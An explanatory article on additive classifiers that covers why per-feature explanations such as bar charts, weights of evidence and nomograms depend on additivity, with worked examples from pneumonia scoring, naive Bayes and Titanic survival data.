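# Additive classifiers: why per-feature explanations depend on additivity, and which models have it

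## What is an additive classifier?

An additive classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories by adding up numbers, one for each feature of the case. A lender using a scorecard, for example, adds points for income and for years at the same address, subtracts points for missed payments, and approves a loan for anyone whose total clears a cutoff. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) likens a whole family of additive models to these credit scorecards. The family interests people who want to explain automated decisions, because each number in the sum is the amount by which one feature counted for or against the outcome.

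Many software tools now print a list like that for all kinds of classifiers, including ones that do not work by adding. The classifier's arithmetic determines whether the list means what it appears to mean.

### From measurements to a label

A classifier takes a description of a case and returns a label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "not spam". The description is a list of features, which are measured inputs such as a patient's age or the presence of a particular word in an email. The usual notation for m features is x_1 to x_m. Many classifiers first compute a score, a single real number g(x), and compare it with a threshold: one label at or above it, the other below. With more than two labels, the classifier computes a score for each and picks the label with the highest. The simplest score in common use is linear:

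g(x) = b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + ... + w_m x_m

Each feature has a weight w_j, which a learning algorithm sets from training data (already labelled cases). The constant b, called the bias or intercept, is the score when every feature equals zero. Subtracting the threshold from b moves the cutoff to zero. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) uses this cutoff and defines the classifier as a step function of the sum that outputs 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise.

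A made-up classifier decides whether an emergency patient probably has pneumonia. It has three features: degrees of body temperature above 37 °C, percentage points of blood oxygen saturation below 98%, and a runny nose (1 for yes, 0 for no), which suggests a common cold instead. Their weights are 1.0, 0.3 and −1.5, and the bias is −1.0. A patient arrives with a temperature of 39 °C, a saturation of 93% and a runny nose.

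| Term | This patient | For pneumonia | Against pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 2 degrees above 37 °C | ■■■■ 2.0 | |
| Oxygen saturation | 5 points below 98% | ■■■ 1.5 | |
| Runny nose | yes | | ■■■ 1.5 |
| Bias | the same for everyone | | ■■ 1.0 |
| Total | | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The score is the difference between the two totals, 1.0. It is above zero, so the label is "pneumonia". A doctor can check the decision by comparing lengths, without knowing what a weight is.

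Each bar is measured from a reference value that someone has to choose, at which the feature adds nothing to the score. The references here are 37 °C, 98% and no runny nose. If the temperature reference were 36 °C instead, the temperature bar would grow to 3.0 and the bias would drop to −2.0, but the score would stay at 1.0.

In some classifiers, the score can also be converted into a probability. Logistic regression, a standard method, produces a score in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the positive label divided by the probability of the negative one. *Additive Logistic Regression* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2000) gives the formula for converting this score to a probability, p = e^g / (1 + e^g), which turns this patient's 1.0 into 73%. The feature contributions add up only on the log-odds scale. Lowering a fever by 1.5 degrees lowers any patient's score by 1.5, but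 the probability falls from 73% to 38% for this patient and only from 99% to 97% for a patient who started with a score of 5.

### From straight lines to curves

A weight makes every degree count the same, all the way down the thermometer. At 35 °C the example classifier would credit the patient with 2.0 points against pneumonia, as though being dangerously cold were a sign of good health. The repair is to replace each product w_j x_j with a function f_j(x_j) of any shape:

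g(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + ... + f_m(x_m)

This is the definition of an additive classifier, and the linear score is the special case in which every f_j is a straight line. For temperature, f_1 could be zero at 37 °C and rise on both sides. The bars work as before, except that their heights come from a curve instead of a multiplication.

Statisticians call an additive classifier a generalized additive model, and the curve for each feature a shape function. *BAM* (2026) describes such a model as a sum of per-feature scores and a bias. For example, the software in *SeqMaestro* (2026) can score a nucleotide sequence in log-odds, using one curve for each of ten features. No term depends on more than one feature, so a biologist can see the whole model by looking at the ten curves.

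The definition excludes any term that depends on two features together. Suppose low oxygen should count twice as much in a patient with a fever. No choice of f_1 and f_2 can produce that, because oxygen's contribution would have to change with temperature. This dependence is called an interaction. Interactions are the only effects an additive classifier can't represent, so the effect of a single feature can have whatever shape the data suggest.

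### ExplainD

In *Visual Explanation of Evidence in Additive Classifiers*, Poulin, Eisner and colleagues (2006) presented ExplainD, a framework that graphically shows the evidence behind a decision for any classifier that adds up its evidence. Many people had already used additive models, but they were the first to treat additivity as a requirement for a kind of explanation. They implemented ExplainD for three common methods: naive Bayes, linear support vector machines and logistic regression.

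The work grew out of a practical concern about molecular biologists. In *Explaining Naïve Bayes Classifications*, an earlier report confined to naive Bayes, Szafron, Greiner and colleagues argued that a scientist who disagrees with an unexplained prediction may come to distrust the whole classifier. They wanted a picture that a scientist with no training in computing could read. But naive Bayes multiplies probabilities, and there is no obvious way to draw how much each factor contributes to a product. Few people can even see whether 2 × 32 × 4 × 32 or 8 × 16 × 8 × 16 is larger. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns these products into the sums 1 + 5 + 2 + 5 = 13 and 3 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 14, which readers can compare at a glance when the terms are drawn as bars laid end to end.

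ExplainD has five capabilities, and they need additivity to very different degrees.

The decision capability shows the predicted label and the strength of the prediction. Any classifier that outputs a score can provide this, whether or not it is additive.

Decision evidence is the bar chart showing how much each feature contributes for or against the label. It requires additivity. Without it, the same oxygen reading could have a bar of one height in a feverish patient and another in one without a fever, so the chart could not give the reading a single contribution that holds for all patients.

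Decision speculation lets the user ask what would happen if a feature had a different value. A computer can answer this for any classifier by rerunning it on the altered data, but additivity lets the user predict the answer from the chart. If the example patient's temperature were lowered to 37.5 °C, the temperature bar would shrink from 2.0 to 0.5, the other bars would stay the same, and the score would fall to −0.5, which would change the label. If two features change at once, their effects on the score add. In a classifier with interactions, changing the temperature might also change the other bars.

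Ranks of evidence order the features by how much they contribute to the classification. Additivity makes it easy to give one ranking for the whole classifier, because the range of f_j is the same for every patient. Without additivity, a feature's rank could depend on the values of the other features.

The source of evidence capability lets a user trace a contribution back to the training data. Additivity helps by giving each feature a separate term to trace, but it is not enough. Naive Bayes estimates each feature's term from simple counts of training cases, so a user can look up the cases that produced a contribution. A linear support vector machine fits all its weights jointly, so no single weight can be traced to a distinct set of cases in this way. In their abstract, Poulin and colleagues offer this capability only "wherever possible".

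The main deployment of ExplainD was Proteome Analyst, a web-based system that predicts properties of proteins, such as their general function and location in the cell. Poulin and colleagues demonstrated ExplainD on that live system and in a downloadable Python version. An outside account, *Computational and experimental approaches to chart the Escherichia coli cell-envelope-associated proteome*, credits the graphical interface with improving users' confidence about why the system preferred one location when the outputs conflicted. Confidence is an unreliable goal, since a persuasive chart can also raise it for a wrong prediction. Szafron and colleagues also wanted explanations to help users spot suspicious training data, which is a better test.

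### Other things called "additive"

The word "additive" causes much confusion in this literature because researchers also use it to describe explanations, an axiom of game theory and collections of decision trees. None of these uses implies that a classifier is additive in the sense defined above.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined a class of "additive feature attribution methods", which explain one prediction of a trained model by giving each feature a number. These numbers and a baseline are supposed to sum to the model's output for that case. Lundberg and Lee call an exact match "local accuracy", and some methods in the class only approximate it. This additivity is a property of the explanation and places no condition on the model, which can be a deep network with interactions throughout. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods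 in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and state that they assume nothing about the model's structure. Linear models, the simplest additive models, mostly fall outside the survey's scope.

When a score is not additive, a per-feature explanation can list amounts that the features never add. Suppose the score is the product x_1 x_2, both features equal 1, and the baseline for each is 0. Two standard explanation methods both assign one half to each feature, and the halves sum to the score of 1. But raising a feature from 0 to 1 adds nothing if the other is still 0, and adds 1 if the other is already 1. This list looks like one from an additive classifier, where a temperature of 39 °C adds 2.0 to the score of every patient who has it.

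In game theory, additivity has a different meaning. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the payoff of a joint venture among its participants, and several explanation methods borrow it by treating features as the participants. Additivity is one of the axioms behind the rule. It requires that when two games are added together, each player's share in the combined game equals the sum of that player's shares in the two separate games. For example, if the same three partners own a bakery and a garage, each partner's share of the joint profit must equal their share of the bakery's profit plus their share of the garage's. The axiom constrains how the payoff is divided but allows any interactions within each game, so a baker and an oven can each be worthless without the other.

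The requirement that the shares sum to the whole payoff is a different axiom from additivity, called efficiency, and Sarpong and Commey list the two separately. So an explanation is called "additive" because it has the property that game theorists call efficiency. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that game theorists themselves have regarded the additivity axiom as a mathematical convenience, since the sum of two games often has no particular meaning. They also show that for a linear model with statistically independent features, Shapley's rule gives each feature its weight times its distance from the average, w_j (x_j − average of x_j). This is the same as the feature's contribution in an additive classifier, with the average as reference. The agreement probably explains some of the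 confusion, because anyone who tries these methods on a linear model first will see no difference.

Tree ensembles are the last source of confusion, and perhaps the most misleading. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, correctly describe a widely used classifier as a sum of "K additive functions" trained "in an additive manner". But each function is a whole decision tree, which can use any of the features, and "in an additive manner" means that the algorithm adds one tree at a time. A tree might test whether the temperature is above 38 °C and, only if it is, whether the oxygen saturation is below 94%. The number at the end of that branch depends on both readings, and a sum of hundreds of such numbers generally can't be split into one term for temperature and another for oxygen saturation.

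Even careful writers switch between the meanings of "additive". Kumar and colleagues call random forests and gradient boosting machines "additive tree-based models" in the same paper in which they argue that Shapley values are of limited use for non-additive models. Friedman and colleagues also use both meanings, but they mark the change. They first define an additive model as a sum of functions of single inputs, then introduce "extended additive models", whose terms may depend on all the inputs. Under the extended definition, a neural network with one hidden layer counts as additive, so you can't tell from the label whether a feature has a contribution of its own.

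Friedman and colleagues also experiment with stumps, which are trees that make a single split and therefore use a single feature. When every tree is a stump, the sum over trees is also a sum over features. The stumps that split on temperature add up to a function of temperature alone, a step function f_1. The same holds for the other features, so the ensemble is an additive classifier.

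## Why does additivity make each feature's contribution well defined?

In the pneumonia example, a temperature of 39 °C contributed 2.0 points to the score. For that number to be the temperature's own contribution, it has to depend only on the temperature and the chosen reference, not on the patient's oxygen reading or the order in which someone counts the features. Additive scores meet this requirement, and when the features can vary freely, no other scores do.

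"Vary freely" means that the classifier can score every combination of the values its features can take. Correlated features can still vary freely. Fever and low oxygen often occur together, but a classifier can score a patient who has only one of them. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) similarly distinguishes interactions, which describe how a model's output responds to its inputs, from correlations between the inputs. The uniqueness result below does not hold for features that constrain one another, such as a patient's age and year of birth.

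### Four descriptions of the same property

When the features vary freely, these statements about a score g are equivalent:

- The score is a sum of one-feature terms, g(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + ... + f_m(x_m).
- Changing one feature from one given value to another changes the score by the same amount, whatever the other features are.
- Every second difference is zero.
- Every mixed partial derivative ∂²g/∂x_i∂x_j, with i and j different, is zero. (This applies only to smooth scores, meaning those with continuous second derivatives.)

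A second difference compares the effect of one feature at two values of another, and four scores are enough to compute it. These are the example classifier's scores for patients without a runny nose:

| | Saturation 98% | Saturation 93% |
|---|---|---|
| 37 °C | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 39 °C | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Going from 37 °C to 39 °C adds 2.0 in both columns, so the second difference is 2.0 − 2.0 = 0. If low oxygen counted double in a feverish patient, the bottom right score would be 4.0. The same rise in temperature would then add 3.5 in the right column but still 2.0 in the left, so the second difference would be 1.5. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, treat the four scores as heights above the corners of a rectangle. Any three of the heights determine a plane, and the second difference is how far the fourth lies above or below that plane.

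The first step of the proof is to subtract the score at x_1 = u from the score at x_1 = v, holding the other features fixed. If the score is a sum of a bias and one term per feature, the bias and all the other terms cancel, which leaves f_1(v) − f_1(u). No other feature appears in that expression, so the change has the same effect whatever the other features' values are.

Constant effects make every second difference zero, because a second difference subtracts the effect of a change in one setting from the effect of the same change in another. The converse also holds. If all second differences are zero, a fever has the same effect in any two patients, even if they differ in every other feature. To see why, we can replace the first patient's other feature values with the second patient's, one at a time. Each replacement changes a single feature, so the effect of the fever stays the same because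 the second difference is zero. After the last replacement, the two patients match in every other feature, so the effect must have been the same in both from the start.

Getting from constant effects back to a sum is the step that produces the contributions. Choose a reference value r_j for each feature, then walk from the reference to the case x by changing one feature at a time. With three features, the scores along the way are

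g(r_1, r_2, r_3) → g(x_1, r_2, r_3) → g(x_1, x_2, r_3) → g(x_1, x_2, x_3)

The three steps add up to the total change, because the scores in between cancel. In the middle step, feature 2 goes from r_2 to x_2 while feature 1 is already at x_1. Since effects are constant, the score would have changed by the same amount with feature 1 still at r_1. The size of the step therefore depends on x_2 and the fixed reference, and on nothing else. Call it f_2(x_2), and define the others in the same way:

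f_j(x_j) = g(the reference, with r_j replaced by x_j) − g(the reference)

Adding the steps to the starting score gives g(x) = g(r) + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_3(x_3). This is a constant, b = g(r), plus a sum of one-feature terms, and the same argument works for any number of features.

For the pneumonia patient, the score starts at −1.0 and moves to 1.0, 2.5 and 1.0 as temperature, saturation and runny nose change in turn. The steps are 2.0, 1.5 and −1.5, which are the heights of the bars. In the reverse order, the score goes from −1.0 to −2.5, −1.0 and 1.0, but each feature's step is the same. Some of the combinations along the way may never have occurred in a real patient, such as this patient's fever with perfect oxygen, which is why the proof needs features that vary freely.

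Checking pairs of features also rules out interactions among three or more, provided the second differences are zero at every setting of the remaining features. For example, if g = x_1 x_2 x_3, the second difference for features 1 and 2 as each goes from 0 to 1 is x_3. This is zero only when x_3 = 0, so checking the pair at that setting alone would miss the interaction.

### Smooth scores and scores with a crease

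For a smooth score, the second difference over a rectangle equals the integral of the mixed partial derivative over that rectangle. So if the derivative is zero everywhere, every second difference is zero. Conversely, if every second difference is zero, the derivative is zero everywhere, because its value at a point is the limit of the second difference divided by the rectangle's area as the rectangle shrinks to that point.

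In *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms*, Ba, Melnyk and colleagues (2024) prove a version for one pair of features at a time. If each feature ranges over an interval and the mixed partial derivative for features i and j is zero, the function is a sum of terms, none of which contains both i and j. The proof writes the function as its value with x_i reset to a reference value, plus its value with x_j reset, minus its value with both reset. This equality holds because the function's second difference in x_i and x_j is zero.

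The integral also gives a bound for scores that are only nearly additive. A second difference is at most the largest mixed partial derivative times the area of the rectangle, so weak interactions can change a contribution only slightly over a small range. Ba and colleagues also give bounds of this sort for interactions among larger groups of features.

Checking for additivity with mixed partial derivatives can fail when a function isn't smooth. Tsang and colleagues give ReLU(x_1 + x_2) as an example of a function with an interaction. ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The function's graph is flat on one side of the line x_1 + x_2 = 0 and a tilted plane on the other, so its mixed partial derivative is zero everywhere except on the crease, where it doesn't exist. Someone who checked derivatives at a million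 random points would almost certainly conclude that the function was additive. Second differences across the crease can detect the interaction because they don't require derivatives. If each feature is −1 or 1, the function is 2 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the second difference is 2.

### When the order of counting matters

The simplest function whose features lack well-defined contributions is the product x_1 x_2, where raising one feature from 0 to 1 changes the output only if the other is already 1. If we move from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by changing one feature at a time, the feature we change last gets a contribution of 1 and the other gets 0. Both orders follow the same procedure and give contributions that add up to the correct total, so nothing in the function justifies choosing one over the other.

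Changing the features gradually doesn't remove the problem. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) studies methods that move from a reference to the case along a continuous path and add up each feature's effect. For the product, a straight diagonal path gives each feature one half, while a path that moves x_1 first gives x_1 0 and the other feature 1. For an additive score, every path with the same endpoints gives feature j the same credit, f_j at the end minus f_j at the start. The endpoints fix the total in both cases, so changing the path can only shift credit between features, and only through interactions.

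Other common procedures don't use a walk. In *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021) wanted to divide an investment fund's performance among the features of its strategy, each of which could be on or off. In one of their examples, either of two features is enough for the full performance of 1. Switching on each feature by itself gives each a credit of 1, for a total of 2. Switching off each feature while the other stays on changes nothing, so both get 0. The table applies these procedures to this example, to the product and to an additive score. Each cell gives the credit for x_1 and then for x_2.

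| Procedure | 2x_1 + 3x_2 | x_1 x_2 | 1 if either feature is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change x_1, then x_2 | 2, 3 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Change x_2, then x_1 | 2, 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Switch on each feature alone, from (0, 0) | 2, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Switch off each feature alone, from (1, 1) | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In a trained model, the disagreement can extend to whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2019) trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. It predicted a 96% probability of survival for a two-year-old boy in second class. They started from the forest's average prediction and fixed the boy's features one at a time. Fixing his sex first lowered the probability by 19 percentage points. When they fixed his ticket class next, the probability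 fell by another 6.6 points, and fixing his age then raised it by 81.2. When they instead fixed his age before his class, age raised the probability by 26.6 points and class raised it by 48.

So the second-class ticket either hurt the boy's chances slightly or helped them a great deal. The two answers for class differ by 54.6 points, and so do the two answers for age, because both gaps are the same second difference. Gosiewska and Biecek trace the gap to an interaction in this forest, where the effect of being a small child depends on the ticket class.

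Banks face the same difficulty when they explain why this year's forecast of loan losses differs from last year's. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes the usual method, "walk analysis", in which an analyst replaces one input at a time, such as the loan portfolio or the economic scenario, and reruns the forecast after each replacement. The resulting changes add up to the whole difference in any order, but because the inputs interact, the amount assigned to each one generally depends on the order. One remedy is to average over all orders, which gives the Shapley value and, for x_1 x_2, the equal halves described earlier. Mei and Lin also warn that some mixtures of old and new inputs won't run, for example when a new version of a model needs data in a new format, so the inputs don't vary freely and some walks are impossible.

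### How far the terms are unique

Two people could decompose the same additive score and write down different curves. Suppose that, for every input,

b + f_1(x_1) + ... + f_m(x_m) = c + h_1(x_1) + ... + h_m(x_m)

If we fix every feature except the first and move all the terms without x_1 to the right-hand side, the left-hand side is f_1(x_1) − h_1(x_1). The right-hand side doesn't change as x_1 varies, so this difference is a constant, k_1. The same argument applies to every other feature, and the biases offset these constants, so c = b + k_1 + ... + k_m.

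The two people have therefore found the same curves, except for vertical shifts. Anything that doesn't depend on those shifts is a fact about the classifier. This includes the effect of changing feature j from u to v, f_j(v) − f_j(u), and the difference between the curve's highest and lowest points.

A weaker result holds for scores with interactions. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves that every real-valued function has a unique smallest collection of feature groups that any decomposition into terms must contain. In x_1 x_2 + x_3, for example, the first two features must share a term, and the third can have its own. This determines which features belong together, but not how to divide credit within a group. An additive score doesn't require dividing credit, because every group is a single feature.

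Fixing the heights requires a convention, and Ba and colleagues describe two. The anchored decomposition makes each term zero at a chosen point, as the pneumonia chart does at 37 °C. The ANOVA decomposition, named after analysis of variance, makes each term average to zero over the values of its feature. *Algorithms for Learning Sparse Additive Models with Interactions in High Dimensions* (2016) uses this averaging to single out one representation of a function whose terms each involve at most two features.

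The choice of reference value can change the sign of a contribution. Suppose a hospital's patients have an average temperature of 37.8 °C. A patient at 37.5 °C then gets +0.5 for temperature when the reference is 37 °C and −0.3 when it is the hospital average. The same reading appears as evidence for pneumonia in the first chart and against it in the second. Both charts are correct, because the first compares the patient with a healthy person and the second with the hospital's average patient. The difference between this patient and one at 39 °C is 1.5 in both charts. In a score with interactions, changing the reference can alter the shapes of the curves as well as their heights.

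### The reference hidden in a coding

A linear score also depends on a choice of reference, even though anyone can compute w_j x_j without naming one. This product is zero when x_j is zero, so whoever decided what zero means for that feature has already chosen the reference. In *Can I Trust You More?*, Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) use these products as attributions. They correctly point out that in a model such as w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2, the same formulas hold for every input, so an explanation of one case also explains the whole model.

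A spam filter might have a feature for whether an email contains a certain word. One programmer codes the feature as z, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and the filter's score is b + 2z. Another codes it as s, with +1 for present and −1 for absent. Since z = (s + 1)/2, the same score is (b + 1) + s.

| | Coded 0 or 1 | Coded −1 or +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | b | b + 1 |
| Weight | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution when the word is present | 2 | 1 |
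| Contribution when the word is absent | 0 | −1 |
| Present minus absent | 2 | 2 |

The two filters give every email the same score and label. But in the first coding a missing word contributes nothing to the score, and in the second it is evidence against spam. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, most of them missing from any given email, the second programmer's chart would have thousands of bars that the first programmer's lacks. Testing the filters on emails can't show which chart is right, because their outputs are identical. The charts match once both programmers measure contributions from the same reference value. If that reference is "absent", a present word contributes 2 in both codings and a missing word contributes 0.

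### Additivity belongs to a scale

A score can also be additive on one scale but not on another. The pneumonia score is additive in log-odds but not in probability. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but raises a probability of 0.953 only to 0.993.

This is enough to make each feature's contribution depend on order again. Suppose a patient starts at a probability of 0.50, one symptom adds 2 to the log-odds and another adds 3. In probability, the first symptom adds 0.38 if it is counted first and 0.04 if it is counted second. The second symptom adds 0.45 if it is counted first and 0.11 if it is counted second. This happens even though the classifier is additive in log-odds, so order-dependent contributions in percentage points, like those for the boy on the Titanic, don't alone prove that a model has interactions in log-odds.

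The choice of scale can even change which feature looks most important. The SHAP documentation page *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* describes a made-up model in which feature A adds 1 to the log-odds when it is above 0, and feature B adds 100 on the rare occasions when it is above 1.5. When both features are 0, neither adds anything, and their contributions measured from the average are −0.5 for A and −6.0 for B in log-odds. In probability they are −0.11 for A and −0.03 for B, so the ranking reverses. A jump of 100 in log-odds can't raise a probability by more than 1, so B's contribution shrinks far more than A's.

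SHAP recommends log-odds for adding and subtracting evidence, and probability for people who care only about changes in percentages. Going from 98% to 99.99% takes 5.3 units of log-odds, while going from 50% to 60% takes only 0.4. To show per-feature bars that add up, someone can draw them in log-odds and convert only the total to a probability. The conversion doesn't change the predicted label, because a higher log-odds always means a higher probability.

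For smooth scores, the additive scale is not a matter of taste. Suppose g is additive and φ is a smooth function that converts it to another scale. The mixed partial derivative of the converted score is

∂²φ(g)/∂x_1∂x_2 = φ''(g) f_1'(x_1) f_2'(x_2)

Where both curves slope, this is zero only if φ'' is zero, which means φ is a straight line. So if two features have sloping curves, the only other additive scales come from stretching the score or shifting its zero point.

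Products of positive factors are the standard case in which a change of scale helps. If g(x) = p_1(x_1) × p_2(x_2) × ... × p_m(x_m) and every factor is positive, the logarithm of g is the sum of the terms log p_j(x_j). In a classifier with additive log-odds, the odds are such a product, so adding 2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 7.4, whatever they were before. *Uncertainty Quantification by Alternative Decompositions of Multivariate Functions* (2013) compares the two forms and shows that a sum of one-feature terms reproduces a purely additive function exactly, as a product of one-feature factors does a purely multiplicative one. Functions that mix the two may be close to either form or to neither.

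If x_1 and x_2 are always positive, taking the logarithm makes their product additive, because log(x_1 x_2) = log x_1 + log x_2. If each can be 0 or 1, no conversion of the score that distinguishes 0 from 1 makes it additive. Changing x_1 from 0 to 1 leaves the converted score the same when x_2 is 0 but changes it when x_2 is 1, whereas in an additive score the change would be the same in both cases.

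Additivity also depends on the choice of features. The product x_1 x_2 equals (x_1 + x_2)²/4 − (x_1 − x_2)²/4, so it is additive if the features are the sum and the difference of the original two. Ba and colleagues developed a method that searches for such combinations by rotating the feature axes to remove as many interactions as possible. However, each contribution then belongs to a combination of the original features. A doctor can act on a contribution from oxygen saturation more easily than on one from temperature minus oxygen saturation.

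## How does naive Bayes add up evidence?

Naive Bayes multiplies one positive factor for each feature, so the logarithm of its result is a sum of one-feature terms. The factors come from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a class given a case's features:

P(+ | x) = P(+) × P(x | +) / P(x)

The plus sign stands for the positive class and x for the list of feature values. P(+) is the prior, the probability of the positive class before the features are known. P(+ | x) is the posterior, its probability given those features. P(x | +), the probability that a positive case has exactly these values, is hard to estimate because thirty yes-or-no features can combine in more than a billion ways, and almost all of those combinations will be missing from any training set.

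Naive Bayes avoids this problem by assuming that the features are independent within each class. Among patients with pneumonia, for instance, fever would have to be equally common in those with low oxygen and those with normal oxygen. P(x | +) is then the product of P(x_1 | +), P(x_2 | +) and so on, and counting positive cases is enough to estimate each factor.

If we divide the posterior of the positive class by that of the negative class, P(x) cancels. Taking the logarithm of what remains gives

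log [P(+ | x) / P(− | x)] = log [P(+) / P(−)] + log [P(x_1 | +) / P(x_1 | −)] + ... + log [P(x_m | +) / P(x_m | −)]

Naive Bayes computes an additive score in log-odds. The bias is the prior log-odds, and each f_j is the logarithm of how many times more common the feature's value is in one class than in the other. If fever is four times as common with pneumonia as without it, a fever adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the score of every patient who has one.

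The independence assumption is usually false, but the score is still additive because the classifier adds the same terms whether or not the features are independent. When features are correlated, the score can include the same evidence twice, which makes the log-odds less accurate. The predicted labels are often still correct. *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (Domingos and Pazzani, 1997) cites experiments in which naive Bayes did surprisingly well on data with obvious dependences between features.

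### Weight of evidence

Codebreakers added up these terms decades before anyone plotted them as bar charts. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good recalls that Alan Turing used the ratio P(E | H) / P(E | not H) in 1941 to measure how strongly evidence E favoured a hypothesis H. Good calls the logarithm of this ratio the weight of evidence. For logarithms to base 10, Turing's unit was the ban, and a tenth of a ban was a deciban. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4, which Good considered roughly the smallest change that people can notice when judging evidence.

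One of Good's examples is a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one third of the time. A six is twice as likely with the loaded die, so each six adds 3 decibans in favour of loading. A roll other than six has probability 2/3 with the loaded die and 5/6 with the fair one, a ratio of 4/5, so it subtracts 1 deciban. Four sixes in ten rolls give about 12 − 6 = 6 decibans, which multiplies the odds of loading by about four.

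The rolls have fixed weights because they are independent once we know which die it is. In general, the weight of two pieces of evidence is the weight of one plus the weight of the other *given the first*. The total is always right, but how it is divided between the two can depend on their order. Suppose one witness only repeats what another said. The testimony the jury hears first carries all the weight, and the other adds nothing. When features are independent within each class, the weight of each doesn't depend on those that came before it, so it is the same in any order.

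### From counts to a term

Suppose a feature is present in 5 of 2,465 positive training cases and in 706 of 1,437 negative ones. Those are rates of 0.2% and 49.1%, so the term for a case with the feature is

log [(5 / 2,465) / (706 / 1,437)] ≈ −5.49

in natural logarithms. The term for a case without the feature is only +0.67, because the feature is missing from nearly all positive cases but also from half the negative ones. Its presence is therefore much stronger evidence than its absence.

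If none of the 2,465 positive cases had the feature, the ratio would be zero and its logarithm minus infinity. A single word could then outweigh all the other evidence. Szafron and colleagues note that in practice every class often has a zero count for some feature, so the classifier ends up dividing zero by zero. The Laplace correction, a common fix, adds 1 to each count and the number of possible values to each total. With two possible values, the term above becomes −5.31, and a count of zero would give −7.10 instead of minus infinity.

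The terms depend on rates, so raw counts can mislead. In Szafron and colleagues' protein data, the word "magnesium" occurred in 13 training proteins labelled "energy metabolism" and only 7 labelled "fatty acid and phospholipid metabolism". The word still favours the fatty acid label, which had far fewer training proteins, because it occurred in about 12% of them, compared with 6% of the energy metabolism proteins.

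### Balance sheets, pies and nomograms

Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones proposed in 1984 that weights of evidence be shown to doctors in a balance sheet, with the findings for a diagnosis on one side and those against it on the other. *Explaining Inference on a Population of Independent Agents Using Bayesian Networks* (Šutovský, 2013) describes their proposal. Ridgeway's lecture *L2 Naïve Bayes Classifier* (2025) includes such a sheet for a woman on parole in the US state of Georgia, listing the evidence for and against a new arrest within three years.

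| For a new arrest | | Against a new arrest | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.31 | Some college education | −0.52 |
| Property offence | 0.28 | Female | −0.49 |
| 1–2 years in prison | 0.11 | Aged 38–42 at release | −0.19 |
| | | No earlier violent conviction | −0.07 |
| Total | 0.70 | Total | −1.27 |

The score of −0.57 corresponds to a probability of 36%. Ridgeway includes the prior in the total weight of evidence, while Good keeps it separate. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the predictions are weak. The classifier was wrong for 37% of the parolees held back for testing, and predicting a new arrest for everyone would have been wrong for about 42%.

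*Method, system, and computer program product for visualizing an evidence classifier*, by Becker, Kohavi and colleagues, describes an interactive display that became the Evidence Visualizer, part of a commercial data-mining package. Each feature value has a pie chart whose slices show how common the value is in each class relative to the others. Selecting a class turns the pies into bars. The "evidence for" bar has height −log(1 − slice), and the "evidence against" bar −log(slice). With two classes, subtracting the second height from the first gives exactly the naive Bayes term. For example, a value three times as common in the positive class has a slice of 3/4, bars of 1.39 and 0.29, and a difference of 1.10, which is log 3.

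In *Graphical Explanation in Belief Networks*, Almond, Madigan and Mosurski (1997) extended the idea to Bayesian networks, which can include links between features. As Šutovský explains, they drew evidence as a flow through channels. A channel's width shows how much evidence could pass through it, and a coloured band inside shows how much does.

A nomogram is simpler to use because it replaces the calculation with rulers on paper. In 2004, Možina, Demšar and colleagues adapted nomograms for logistic regression, some of which cancer doctors already used, to naive Bayes in *Nomograms for Visualization of Naive Bayesian Classifier*. Their example predicts who survived the Titanic from records of 2,201 people, 711 of whom survived. Each feature has a horizontal ruler marked with its values, and a scale at the top converts positions on the rulers into points.

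To find the position for first class, they start with its 203 survivors and 122 deaths. The odds of survival in first class were 203/122 = 1.67, compared with 711/1,490 = 0.48 for everyone on board. The ratio of these odds equals P(first class | survived) / P(first class | died), and its logarithm is 1.25. The largest term, 1.74 for being female, sets the scale at 100 points. Their counts give these positions:

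| Ruler | Points |
|---|---|
| Sex | male −33, female 100 |
| Class | crew −24, third −20, second 23, first 72 |
| Age | adult −3, child 48 |

For a child in first class, "child" on the nomogram's age ruler lines up with 48 on the points scale above it, and "first class" on the class ruler lines up with 72. The total is 120, and the scale at the bottom shows a probability of about 80% beside that total. The feature with the longest ruler, here sex, can change the score most.

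The child's sex is unknown, so it contributes 0 points. If no features are known, the total is 0 and the probability is 32%, the survival rate of everyone on board. A logistic regression nomogram usually puts one value of each feature at 0 instead, so the user has to specify every feature.

When Možina and colleagues compared the naive Bayes and logistic regression nomograms for the Titanic data, the only noticeable difference was the position of "crew". The crew were all adults and mostly men, so the independence assumption was especially inaccurate for them. Logistic regression can adjust for this overlap between features because it fits its weights jointly.

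### Ignoring a feature and switching it off

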